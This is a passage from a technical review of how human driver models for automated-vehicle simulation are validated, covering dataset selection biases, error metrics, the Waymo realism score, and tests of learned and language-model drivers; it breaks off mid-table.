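Two vehicles count as interacting if the difference between their arrival times at the merge point, $\Delta T$, is at most 3 s. For example, if a motorway car is 100 m from the merge point at 20 m/s and a merging car is 60 m away at 15 m/s, they would arrive after 5 s and 4 s. The difference is 1 s, so they count as interacting. Under a separate rule for stop signs, a wait of more than 3 s counts as an interaction.

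For lane changes and slip roads, where drivers can merge at different places, Zhan and colleagues use the point where the merge happened. If a driver wanted to move across but gave up, there is no such point, so the rule seems to miss the encounter. A model tested only on completed merges could predict refusals poorly without anyone noticing.

Jiang and colleagues look for vehicles whose projected paths cross within 5 s and whose arrival times differ by less than 3 s. They then calculate the intensity of the interaction, which they define as the smallest total acceleration or braking that would resolve the conflict.

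For example, suppose two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s, 90 m from the merge point, and need to arrive 1 s apart. One of them can do this by braking at about 1.3 m/s². If both wait until they are 60 m away, one has to brake at 2.5 m/s². Interactions are therefore less intense when drivers act early, and a test that uses the most intense ones is biased towards encounters in which drivers acted late. Selecting encounters by hard braking, as some researchers have done, has the same drawback.

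Zhan and colleagues used rules to find 13,375 interacting pairs in the INTERACTION recordings, while Jiang and colleagues found 19,420 events. The counts aren't directly comparable, since one event can involve several vehicles. But the choice of test cases clearly affects how well a model scores. MTR, a leading model for predicting paths, predicted an end position too far from the real one in 19% of cases on the full Waymo test set and in 36% on the 1,000 most intense interactions.

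Some selection rules are only loosely related to interaction. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (2023) selects exiD scenes with four vehicles, at least one of which changes lanes, whether or not the lane change affected anyone. Two cars on crossing roads may also seem to be in conflict when one is about to stop at a red light. Wang and colleagues would not count this as an interaction, but a researcher needs to know the colour of the light to exclude it. In the raw Waymo data, 71.7% of traffic-light states are unknown or missing, according to a study cited in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025).

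*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) recommends selecting data by manoeuvre, such as all lane changes or all left turns across traffic, instead of by details such as speed. This seems safest because it keeps the early, easy and abandoned encounters, as long as the definition of the manoeuvre includes attempts.

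### Rare conflicts

SHRP2 drivers had roughly one crash, often a minor one, every 56,000 km. At that rate, the 45,000 km of driving in highD would include less than one crash on average. A model could therefore match highD closely and still be wrong about how people behave just before a collision.

Datasets built to capture conflict overrepresent it. Zhan and colleagues chose their sites and times to capture many interactions, and Ettinger and colleagues selected their clips from a collection orders of magnitude larger. Such data can show how people behave in a conflict, but not how often conflicts occur. A developer who wants realistic simulated traffic needs both kinds of information, probably from different datasets.

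The search for near-crashes in SHRP2 also biased the sample. An algorithm looked for signs such as harsh braking, swerving or the activation of a safety system, and people then checked the video. The search probably missed cases in which two cars passed dangerously close and neither driver reacted, and these cases would be especially useful for testing a model of distraction.

### Vehicles that influence the traffic they record

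An automated vehicle with sensors on its roof is easy to recognise, and other drivers may treat it differently. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) gives this as a reason to prefer drone recordings. Every Waymo clip includes a Waymo vehicle, so the vehicle's presence may affect even encounters between two human drivers.

Zhang and colleagues found differences that might reflect this. When a traffic light turned green, the second human driver in the queue followed the first by an average of 2.89 s in the Waymo data, compared with 2.31 s in an earlier study of three US junctions. But the junctions differed, and Waymo smooths its trajectories using later frames, which can blur the moment when a car starts or brakes.

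Zhang and colleagues also compared the Waymo data with helicopter recordings of driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2023, and concluded that the Waymo data contain too few short headways and sudden decelerations. This is weaker evidence about human drivers, because much of the comparison concerns automated cars, whose software had changed between the two sets of recordings. The smoothing is still a concern for anyone testing a model of reaction times.

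People who know that researchers are recording them may also drive more carefully. This affects SHRP2 more than drone data, and is why Siebinga and colleagues prefer recordings that drivers don't notice.

### Behaviour from one country's roads

Rahmani and colleagues note that the main datasets come from a handful of US and European cities and Singapore. A model fitted to these datasets may be unrealistic in the dense mixed traffic of many South and Southeast Asian cities. The INTERACTION dataset is more international, but about 12 of its 16.5 hours come from the United States.

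The dataset includes roundabouts with similar priority rules in the United States, Germany and China, but only one in each country, and the Chinese recording contains just 227 vehicles. If drivers in the Chinese recording accept shorter gaps, the cause could be national habits, the shape of the roundabout or the traffic that day.

### Which simulator results carry over to the road

Simulator results can match real driving in absolute numbers, or only in the direction of an effect, such as drivers leaving more room when they go faster. Matching the direction is much easier.

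The glance experiment by Pekkanen and colleagues is a rare case in which the same people followed a car both on a runway and in virtual reality. The relationship between headway and glances was similar in both settings, but the headways and the crash rate differed.

Speed is difficult to judge in a simulator because drivers don't feel the car accelerate, and a narrow screen shows less of the road moving past. Siebinga and colleagues (2021) add that simple simulators with a view from above provide neither looming nor a realistic sense of risk. They warn that people may behave differently even in realistic simulators. The Delft merging experiment used a view from above, so it cannot test whether looming determines when a driver brakes. Its participants could also see both cars throughout and never had to check a mirror.

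Willingness to take risks is probably the result that transfers least to real traffic. The Delft drivers risked only a 20 s wait if they collided. If making room delays a driver by 1 s, one who only wants to save time should hold their speed whenever the chance of a collision is below 5%. Hardly anyone would accept a risk that high on a motorway. The instruction to avoid collisions should have made the participants more careful, but probably not as careful as real danger would.

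The effect of the starting positions on who goes first is therefore more likely to hold on the road than the drivers' risk thresholds or the gaps they left. But the real merge would have to be similar, and the result could change if one driver had right of way.

### Recording the state of both drivers

Several datasets now cover both the driver's state and the traffic outside. Chi and colleagues used video and labels from one of these, AIDE. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) describes another, UD-FSG, which records the driver's face and gaze and marks the vehicles and pedestrians ahead. A researcher could use it to check whether a driver looked at a merging car. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026) adds simulated drives with synchronised signals from the driver, but focuses on roadworks.

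Each of these records the state of only one driver. None of the datasets in the table records gaze or physiology for both drivers in the same encounter, though a less well-known dataset may. StrangeLand comes closest, but it records both drivers' head direction, not their gaze.

Privacy is one obstacle to collecting and sharing these data. Nobody can recognise a driver in video taken by a drone at high altitude, so researchers can publish the trajectories. Recordings from inside a car can reveal the driver's face and daily movements, and Krajewski and colleagues note that SHRP2 is not freely available. Recording two interacting drivers from inside their cars would also need consent from both, and a participant may interact with a stranger who hasn't given it.

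Recording both drivers is also expensive, and encounters between equipped cars are rare. If researchers equipped 1% of the cars in a town, both cars would be equipped in only about 1 in 10,000 random encounters, and few of those would involve a conflict. Even studies that record only one driver tend to be small and unrepresentative. For example, the UD-FSG team recruited 41 professional drivers, all men, and lost the data from six to a storage fault (*SGAP-Gaze*, 2026).

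Researchers could avoid most of these problems by tracking both drivers' eyes in a coupled simulator. The participants would be volunteers, and every encounter could involve a conflict. *MRDrive* (2026) describes open-source software that several studies of human interaction have already used. The drivers would still face no real consequences, so researchers would need to check the results against recordings of real merges.

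## What it means for a driver model to be valid, and the tests for it

A researcher who calls a driver model valid may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own test. The following examples are for a model of the motorway driver at the slip road.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model fits the data | Compare its output with the merges used to set its parameters |
| It predicts new data | Compare its output with merges left out of the fitting |
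| It reproduces known behaviours | Check for specific patterns, such as drivers changing lanes to let someone in |
| It has the right internal mechanism | Change one cause, such as where the driver is looking, and see whether the matching part of the model changes |
| It is good enough for a stated use | Decide how much error that use can tolerate, then measure the error |

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. The IDM is good enough for studying motorway jams, although its simulated drivers never look away from the road. A model with the right mechanism can also predict badly if the recordings leave out an input it needs, such as the driver's gaze.

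### Why average error misleads

Suppose that, five seconds into an encounter, half of motorway drivers are 10 m ahead of the merging car and half are 10 m behind it. A model that always predicts the midpoint is wrong by 10 m every time, while a model that picks ahead or behind at random, in the same proportions as the drivers, is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 m the other half.

The usual measure is root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging them. The midpoint model has an RMSE of 10 m, and the model that copies people has an RMSE of √((0² + 20²)/2), or about 14 m. The midpoint model therefore gets the better score, even though no driver behaves as it predicts and it puts both cars in the same place.

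Without the squaring, both models score 10 m. Researchers often let a model make several attempts and count only the closest one. With 32 attempts, the model that copies people scores almost zero and the midpoint model still scores 10 m. But this measure barely penalises a model for getting the proportions wrong. A model in which 90% of drivers go ahead would score about 0.3 m, because 32 attempts nearly always include at least one driver who falls back.

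### Calibration, held-out data and parameter recovery

To calibrate a model, a researcher searches for the parameter values that bring its output closest to a set of recordings. A close fit alone is weak evidence of validity, because extra parameters make it easier to achieve. In held-out testing, the researcher fits the model to some of the data and tests it on the rest.

How the data are divided between fitting and testing determines what the test can show. If the same driver appears in both sets, the model may do well because it has learned that driver's habits. Leaving all of a driver's data out of the fitting tests whether the model works for other drivers, and leaving out a site tests whether it works at other sites. A demanding test for a model of distraction would be to fit it to normal driving and then use it to predict driving during a phone call. Kashifi did not test the workload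 model this way, because Kashifi fitted it to the normal and distracted drives separately.

Even a model that predicts well can have the wrong parameter values, because different values may produce the same driving. Saifuzzaman's task-difficulty formula is an example. With $\gamma=1$ and both cars travelling at 20 m/s, these two drivers accelerate identically at every gap:

| | Preferred headway $T$ | Perceived risk from impairment $r$ |
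|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired driver | 1.5 s | 0 |
| Impaired driver who compensates | 1.2 s | 0.35 |

At 10 m/s, their desired gaps still differ by only about 1%. The difference grows when a car is closing on the one ahead, so recordings of steady following can't show whether a driver is impaired, but recordings of approaches might.

Siebinga and colleagues tuned the length of the zone in which a simulated driver avoids other cars. Lengths of 15 m and 20 m did equally well on the 15 lane changes they used, so they kept the value that matched their initial guess.

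Parameter recovery can reveal the problem before anyone collects data. The researcher simulates drivers with known parameter values, adds realistic measurement error, fits the model to the simulated driving and checks whether the estimates match the known values. If the simulated drivers in the table only ever followed at a steady speed, the fit could return the values in either row. Successful recovery shows that researchers could estimate the parameters from the data if people drove as the model assumes, but it doesn't show that people drive that way.

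### The manoeuvre first, then the safety margins

In the 2021 paper that recommends selecting recordings by manoeuvre, Siebinga and colleagues also propose testing a model in two stages. The tactical stage checks whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as the person. The operational stage checks how it carries out that manoeuvre, such as how much room it leaves. A single measure of distance error can hide a serious mistake, because a small sideways error may be enough to hit a car in the next lane.

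They tried this on a driver model copied from Sadigh and colleagues' automated-vehicle controller. The simulated driver maximises a reward with four parts: keeping a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights for these parts that best explain a person's recorded driving as an attempt to maximise that reward.

The researchers tried to fit a separate simulated driver to each of 5,581 recorded lane changes to the left from the highD motorway dataset. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them. For each of the other 3,279, they put the simulated driver back in the same situation.

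| What the simulated driver did | Share of 3,279 runs |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another car | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The simulated drivers crashed or left the road in 41.7% of runs, while no person in these recordings did. The test conditions were easy, since each simulated driver had been fitted to the same situation it was tested on and was given the exact future movements of the surrounding cars. The model therefore does not even fit the data.

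In the runs where the simulated driver changed lanes, its average time gap to the car ahead at the lane change was 0.85 s, compared with 1.05 s for people. Based on the closing speeds, the time to collision was about 2.1 s for the model and 5.3 s for people.

The fitting caused many of the crashes. The reward penalises being near another car, and the size of the penalty zone is fixed. When a person moved into a gap inside that zone, the fitting could reproduce this only by giving the penalty a very low weight, which would make an ordinary driver look reckless to a psychologist reading the weights. With so low a weight, the simulated driver had little reason to avoid the car ahead and ran into it.

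The results are not evidence against inverse reinforcement learning in general. This model planned only 0.2 s ahead, so its planning could not account for the later benefits of a lane change. Siebinga and colleagues blame the assumed reward more than the method.

They also accept that an inaccurate model may be good enough if the automated vehicle using it still drives safely. Judging this requires a maximum acceptable error for the particular vehicle and situation, which they could not set because they tested the driver model without a controller.

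### Looking for specific behaviours

A model can also avoid crashes and still fail to reproduce how people treat one another. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared three models on recordings from two California motorways, US-101 and I-80. Each model received three seconds of traffic and predicted the next five.

| Model | RMSE after 1 s | RMSE after 5 s | Considers other vehicles |
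|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-LSTM, a neural network | 0.57 m | 4.49 m | Yes |
| IPBT, which combines candidate paths | 1.16 m | 5.62 m | Yes |
| BIP-KM, which infers each driver's goal | 0.59 m | 6.21 m | No |

All three models reproduced almost perfectly how a car's lead affects which car passes the merge point first ($R^2$ above 0.99). BIP-KM did so without taking other vehicles into account, so correctly predicting which car goes first is poor evidence that a model captures interaction.

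The researchers then looked for courtesy lane changes, in which a motorway driver moves over to let a merging car in. On US-101, drivers changed lanes more often when they and the merging car were due to arrive within a second of each other (p = 0.037, five seconds before the merge). None of the models reproduced this difference. CSP-LSTM had the lowest average error but predicted the fewest of these lane changes on both motorways.

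The human effect is uncertain, though. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five time windows on each motorway, and only one of the ten comparisons was significant, which could easily happen by chance. They also counted every lane change in the window as potentially courteous, whatever the driver's reason.

The comparison may be unfair to the models too, because it used only each model's most likely path. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% chance of a lane change in each of ten encounters. People would change lanes in about three of them, but the model's most likely path would never include a lane change. A fairer test would draw paths at random from the model's predictions and count the lane changes.

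With every model, vehicles also came within 0.3 m of each other more often than in the recorded traffic. Some of these close passes may result from the test setup, because the surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements and could not make room for a predicted car that strayed from its real path.

### A psychological model against learned predictors

In their 2023 study of drivers at junctions, Schumann and colleagues also compared the Commotions model with two data-driven ones. Trajectron++ is a neural network that predicts paths, and logistic regression is a simple statistical method that predicts whether a driver will accept a gap. Only one of the three datasets came from real roads, which were German roundabouts filmed by drone. The other two, of left turns and junction crossings, came from driving simulators.

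The researchers randomly split each dataset ten times. They also made one harder split by reserving for testing the most unusual decisions, such as accepting a very short gap. A model that has learned only typical behaviour should do badly on those decisions.

At the roundabouts, with random divisions, the average path error was 1.08 m for Commotions, 1.33 m for logistic regression and 1.43 m for Trajectron++. Commotions predicts only whether and when a driver enters the gap, so the researchers used two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on accepted gaps and one on rejected gaps, to turn its predictions into paths. The 1.08 m is therefore the error of Commotions and Trajectron++ combined.

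Predicting whether a driver would take the gap is a cleaner test. On the unusual decisions, Commotions was significantly better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons and worse in none. It was never significantly better than Trajectron++ on these decisions, and was worse in two of the eight.

This is moderate support for the claim that the model predicts new data. Psychological theory seems to have made it more robust than a simple regression, but not more robust than a neural network, Trajectron++. Trajectron++ had the advantage of receiving positions in two dimensions, whereas Commotions received only each car's speed and distance along its path. But the study also limited all the models to two vehicles and two moments of history, the most Commotions can handle. Trajectron++ can use more, so the study does not show which model would predict better in ordinary use.

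### Scoring a whole distribution

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that avoids much of the averaging problem by comparing a spread of simulated futures with what happened. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users in each scene.

To score speed, the software pools each road user's simulated speeds from all 32 runs into a histogram. If 25% of those speeds fall in the same bin as the real speed at a given moment, that moment gets a likelihood of 0.25. The software then takes the geometric mean of the likelihoods across moments, so 0.25 and 0.04 give 0.10. It does the same for acceleration, turning, distance to other road users, collisions, leaving the road and so on. Each scene's score is a weighted average of these measures, and the final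 score is the average over all scenes.

At the slip road, the model that copies the human split would score about 0.5 whichever way the real driver went, and the midpoint model would score almost zero. The challenge's ranking of real entries also differs from a ranking by average position error. In 2023, MVTE won with a score of 0.645 and an average error of 3.86 m, while MTR+++ scored 0.608 with an error of 2.13 m.

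Averaging plain likelihoods over scenes could favour simulated drivers who are more alike than real ones. Suppose 70% of drivers make room in a certain situation, and each scene contains one driver in that situation. A model that copies this proportion gets an average likelihood of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model in which every driver makes room gets about 0.70. This probably isn't the main effect in practice, since Montali and colleagues found that varied simulations from one model scored 11% higher than 32 identical ones.

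Scores from different years are not comparable because, as Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains, the 2025 version added a measure of running red lights and changed how it calculates time to collision. To compare models across years, *RLFTSim* (2026) applies the 2025 weights to all of them and assumes a perfect traffic-light score for older entries.

| Version | Simulated traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Random movement | 0.155 |
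| 2023 | Everyone keeps their last speed and direction | 0.287 |
| 2023 | MVTE, the winner | 0.645 |
| 2023 | The real recording, repeated 32 times | 0.722 |
| 2025 | Everyone keeps their last speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| 2025 | SMART-R1, a learned model | 0.7855 |

The 2025 figures come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026). Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026, but according to its *Challenges* page, researchers can still submit to the leaderboards.

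Even the real recording does not score 1, because the histogram pools speeds from the whole eight seconds. Pooling also removes most information about timing. A driver who travels at 20 m/s for four seconds and then 15 m/s for four gets the same speed histogram as one who does the reverse. The score is therefore a poor test of reaction time, which is central to models of attention.

### What the realism score rewards

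Cornelisse tested the score with artificial drivers in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Collisions and leaving the road now account for half of the score. It counts only whether a collision happened in each run, so a car that collides throughout one run barely lowers its score. One brief collision in each of the 32 runs cuts the score from 0.82 to 0.57.

Errors in the recordings make this worse. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Nearly all of the collisions must be labelling mistakes, because the dataset shows normal driving. Cornelisse then scored exact copies of the recorded drivers, changed only so that the copies never collided or left the road. The copies scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

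A simulated driver can also lose points for a valid alternative to the recorded behaviour. In an example from *SPACeR* (2025), the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the simulated one received a low map score for continuing safely along the road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more and completed its trips less often than agents that scored 0.725.

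*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compares SUMO with learned models on the 2024 version of the benchmark. SUMO is a traffic simulator in which each car follows fixed rules for keeping a distance, changing lanes and crossing junctions. It needed fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while SMART, the best learned model in the comparison, had 8 million.

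| | SUMO | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 0.653 | 0.751 |
| Movement | 0.329 | 0.445 |
| Interaction | 0.715 | 0.805 |
| Staying on the road | 0.759 | 0.857 |
| Position error, closest of 32 attempts | 5.83 m | 1.54 m |

SUMO reached 86.9% of SMART's realism score, although its closest attempt was typically almost four times as far from the real path as SMART's. The percentage overstates how close SUMO came, because even a random driver scores above zero. Cornelisse's scored 0.454. If a random driver would score the same here, SUMO's improvement over it was about two-thirds of SMART's. This is only a rough estimate, since Cornelisse used a different, cleaned set of scenes.

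SUMO's interaction score was 89% of SMART's, partly because simple rules describe much of ordinary traffic over eight seconds. But SUMO cannot simulate a driver nudging forward to signal intent, one of the main forms of implicit communication. The score measures collisions, distances and time to collision, and a car can keep a normal distance without negotiating with other road users. A model can therefore score highly and still miss the behaviour that psychological models are meant to explain.

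The comparison changes in longer, 60-second simulations. SUMO's off-road rate was 0.7% and SMART's was 2.1%, while their collision rates were similar (0.47% and 0.35%). SUMO's off-road rate is low partly because its cars can move only along a predefined road network. Liang shows one scene in which SMART's left-turning cars failed to give way and caused several collisions.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) supplements the score with rates of abnormal events among all moving road users. These rates should help catch implausible driving, but the evaluation still compares simulated traffic with recordings. The challenge also lets entrants control the automated vehicle, so it does not test how simulated drivers respond to an unfamiliar one. Counterfactual validity means a model responds correctly when another vehicle does something absent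 from the recorded data. Rahmani and colleagues list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation neglected.

### Testing the psychological part

None of these scores measures whether a latent variable describes anything inside the driver. Lu, Zhu and Wang's simulator gives each road user four latent variables, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. It calculates each one from the recorded path, as roughly how many standard deviations that person's driving is from normal in similar scenes. An engineer can change these values to make a simulated driver faster or more careful.

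This is useful for testing, but Lu and colleagues do not claim that what a driver values can be inferred from the numbers. A cautious driver and a considerate one could get the same safety number.

To test whether a variable measures what it is named after, a researcher has to compare it with a measure that doesn't come from the car's movement. An estimate of attention could be checked against eye tracking, and an estimate of social value orientation against the money-sharing questionnaire. Schwarting and colleagues could not give that questionnaire to the drivers in their motorway recordings, because nobody knew who the drivers were. Sadigh and colleagues came closer to an independent check, because they knew when each driver was playing a game on a phone.

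A fair comparison has to allow for measurement error. If two measures capture exactly the same trait, the highest correlation they can be expected to show is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities, meaning how well each measure correlates with a repeat of itself. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and an estimate from a single merge has 0.5. The ceiling is then 0.63, so a correlation of 0.3 would be weak support rather than a failure. A researcher needs at least two merges per driver to estimate the second reliability, and most traffic recordings show each driver only once.

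Correlation alone might still mislead, because young drivers, for example, could be both less attentive and more hurried. An experiment could separate the two by giving some drivers a deadline and others a phone task. The researcher would first check by parameter recovery that the planned merges can distinguish the two effects, then fit the model to each group. The deadline should change the weight on saving time but not the attention parameter, and the phone task should do the opposite. If both parameters changed in both groups, the model might still predict merges well, but there would be no good reason to call one of them "attention".

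## Machine-learned drivers and language models under the same tests

Neural networks, rather than hand-written equations, now produce the simulated traffic that scores highest for realism. Most of these networks have no variable for what a driver feels or believes, but researchers have added "personalities", "styles" and written descriptions to some. These labels need the same check as a parameter called "attention", because they may describe only how a car moved.

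### How learned drivers work

The simplest learned drivers copy recorded human actions, a method called behaviour cloning, and their small errors build up in closed-loop simulation. Rahmani and colleagues add that such a model can match recorded traffic and still respond implausibly when another vehicle behaves differently than it did in the recording.

Many newer models, including SMART, work like language models, which repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word). SMART predicts the next motion token, a half-second piece of movement from a fixed vocabulary. For each road user, it gives every possible movement a probability and draws one. It then updates the scene and repeats. At the slip road, the simulated driver can speed up in some runs and fall back in others, instead of always taking the midpoint between the two.

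*RLFTSim* notes that half-second pieces may make simulated drivers less responsive. If a driver can react to a randomly timed event only when the next piece begins, the wait adds an average of 0.25 s to the reaction time. This equals the delay Saifuzzaman used for drivers on the phone.

In reinforcement learning, a network is trained in simulation to repeat actions that lead to a high reward, but nobody knows the right reward for driving like a person. *RLFTSim* fine-tunes SMART using the Waymo benchmark's realism score. It simulates each scene several times, then recalculates the score with each simulation left out. Suppose the scores without simulations A, B, C and D are 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, which average 0.73. Leaving out A gives the lowest score, 0.03 below the average, so A receives a reward of +0.03. D receives −0.03 because the score without it is 0.03 above the average.

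Rewarding the network for its realism score raised that score from 0.7804 to 0.7830 on validation data. Rewarding it only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered the score to 0.7786. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also applies reinforcement learning to a next-token traffic model. However, once a network has been trained on the realism score, the score is no longer an independent test of it.

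### Learned personalities and driving styles

*TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) gives each simulated road user a destination and a "personality", a list of 16 numbers that stays fixed during the simulation. The network infers these numbers from a recording and uses them to reconstruct the road user's path. These numbers therefore capture whatever the destination doesn't explain about the path.

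When the network inferred the personality only from past movement, the closest of its six predicted paths was on average 1.29 m from the real one. When it used the complete recording, including the future movement, its single predicted path was 0.96 m away. Giving it only the true destination made no difference, so the improvement probably came mostly from the 16 numbers that represent the personality.

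Those numbers contain information about what the driver was about to do, which depends partly on other people. If a motorway driver fell back because the merging car accelerated hard, the "personality" may include that reaction. A simulated driver with the same numbers might then fall back even when the merging car hesitates. To justify calling the numbers a personality, researchers would have to show that the same person gets similar numbers in encounters with different people.

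Style clusters are easier to interpret. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorted recorded drivers into groups it called aggressive, normal and cautious, according to how much time they spent at high, medium or low risk. It based risk on headway and closing speed to the car ahead. For each group, it inferred a reward that would explain the driving, then trained simulated drivers to maximise that reward.

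"Aggressive" here means only that a driver spent a lot of time close to the car ahead or closing on it quickly. That could describe a distracted driver, or someone driving at 30 m/s when another car cuts in 15 m ahead, leaving a 0.5 s headway the driver didn't choose. In a test of how well they generalised, the simulated drivers had a collision rate of 6.91%, far too high for ordinary traffic.

Engineers can turn up such settings to create more extreme drivers, but Rahmani and colleagues warn that this may produce "sim-native" behaviour, which is consistent within the simulation but matches no observed human driving.

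### Two language models in the merging experiment

General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people drive, so they might be able to imitate a driver without any traffic data. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested this with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each model ten times in each of the 11 conditions of the Delft merging experiment.

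Separate copies of the same model controlled the two cars. The researchers instructed each copy to drive like a human, avoid collisions and keep a careful distance. Once a second, it received the speeds, the distances, two seconds of history and its own previous plan as text. It then had to choose between merging first and yielding, and write its accelerations for the next four seconds. The car carried out the first second of each plan.

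| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of projected headway on going first | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Effect of relative speed on going first | −3.30 | −0.57 (not significant) | +2.12 |
| Collisions | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge point, without collisions | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

(Siebinga and colleagues reported an average human gap of 4.5 m from the same experiment, so the gaps are best compared only within this table.)

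Both language models were more likely to go first when they had a headway advantage, as people are. They also changed speed in steps. They could replan only once a second, which made steps more likely but didn't guarantee them, since a plan could change the acceleration every 0.2 s.

Neither model reproduced the effect of relative speed. With the projected headway unchanged, being 0.8 m/s faster makes a person much less likely to go first, but it raises Gemini's odds of going first more than fivefold. People probably respond to seeing the slower car in front. Gemini received the distance between the cars as a number but may have reasoned that the faster car should go first. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that text may be a poor format for weighing headway and speed together, or that the training data may be biased.

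Gemini's average gap was almost identical to people's, but it had 28 collisions in 110 trials, while people had 28 in 990. The average leaves out collisions, so it doesn't show how often the cars failed to leave any gap. By contrast, the o3 drivers left more than twice as much room as people and never crashed, so traffic made up of them would be too easy for an automated vehicle.

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt one at a time. When they removed either the previous plan or the explicit choice between merging first and yielding, o3 showed the same effect of relative speed as human drivers and matched all five human patterns they checked. The same changes made Gemini less human-like, and removing the choice also raised its collision rate to 38.18%.

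Removing the instruction to drive like a human left the number of human patterns unchanged for both models, and Gemini's collision rate fell to 14.55%. That fall could be due to chance, since Gemini had only 55 trials without the instruction. Even so, the result shows why a written description such as "a cautious driver" isn't evidence of how the simulated driver will behave.

Mohammad and colleagues did not fit either model to the merging data, which makes o3's performance with the original prompt impressive. But choosing the prompt that makes a model behave most like people would be a form of fitting, and that prompt would need to be tested on conditions not used to choose it.

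Both models date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. Better reasoning would probably reduce Gemini's collisions, but it might not make a model more human-like, because people misjudge speeds and sometimes crash, whereas these models received exact measurements.

In a different test, described in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a person drove straight ahead in one simulator while a human or a language model turned left in another, then judged which it was. The paper concludes that its model is close to human. The test is useful for finding obviously artificial behaviour, but a person is unlikely to notice from a few encounters that a driver responds to relative speed in the wrong direction.

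### HDSim's distorted perception

*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes HDSim, a system in which an existing driving program controls each car using an overhead image of its surroundings. A language model writes code that distorts this image according to a description of the driver.

The distortions change what the driving program perceives, and the program responds normally to the distorted input. They come in three layers: personality, such as aggressiveness, stays fixed; fatigue and drunkenness change periodically; and distraction begins at random moments. An aggressive driver sees the cars ahead as further away than they are, and a drunk driver may see straight lane markings as curved.

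In the running IDM example, a driver who perceives a 40 m gap as 50 m accelerates at about 0.39 m/s² instead of 0.16 m/s². A driver who sees the gap correctly but prefers a shorter headway could accelerate at the same rate.

Distorted perception plausibly represents distraction or drunkenness, but it is a doubtful way to represent aggression. A hostile driver at the slip road speeds up to block the merging car because it is near, and would have no reason to do so if they thought it was far away.

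Li and colleagues put 30 of these cars on simulated roads with a driving system under test. They report that HDSim uncovers up to 68% more failures, but their tables show drops in a driving score, not counts of failures. The 68% seems to refer to a system called AIM, whose score fell by 67.6% when all surrounding drivers were aggressive and by 24.5% in traffic with a mixture of driver types.

### Whether finding more failures shows realism

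More failures by automated vehicles in simulated traffic show that the traffic is harder to handle, but separate evidence is needed to show that the simulated drivers are realistic. For example, a simulated driver that deliberately rammed every automated vehicle would cause many failures without behaving like a person.

The proportion of each kind of driver in a simulation also affects the crash rate it produces. Suppose an automated vehicle crashes in 0.1% of encounters with attentive drivers and 5% of encounters with distracted ones. If 2% of drivers are distracted, it crashes in about 0.2% of all encounters. A simulation in which every driver is distracted would give a crash rate about 25 times as high, even if each one behaved exactly like a real distracted driver.

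Some of HDSim's results are also hard to explain psychologically. The score of one tested system, InterFuser, fell by 52.3% among drunk drivers and 35.4% among distracted ones, but by only 31.3% among drivers who were both. It fell by 21.9% among cautious drivers, but by only 14.7% among cautious drivers who were also drunk. The tests used ten routes, each repeated three times, so these differences may be largely noise.

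Li and colleagues offer separate evidence of realism. They matched three simulated crashes to official reports of similar real ones, though a large crash database will contain something similar to most plausible crashes. They also had five drivers label 3,901 recorded trajectories as aggressive, cautious, fatigued or distracted, and trained classifiers on these labels. On a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, the classifiers scored about 98% at recognising HDSim's aggressive and cautious drivers, 72.7% for fatigued drivers and only 45.0% for distracted ones.

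The trajectories came from the INTERACTION dataset, which contains no information about the drivers' state. The labels therefore record what five people thought tired or distracted driving looks like. HDSim's fatigued drivers may fit that idea but not behave like drivers who are actually tired.

### Learned and rule-based drivers on a motorway

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted three rule-based models and three neural networks to the highD motorway recordings, then used each model to control simulated traffic. The Gipps and Krauß models are older car-following models similar in purpose to the IDM. All three rule-based models used MOBIL for lane changes.

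| Model | Crash rate | Left the road | Mismatch with human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
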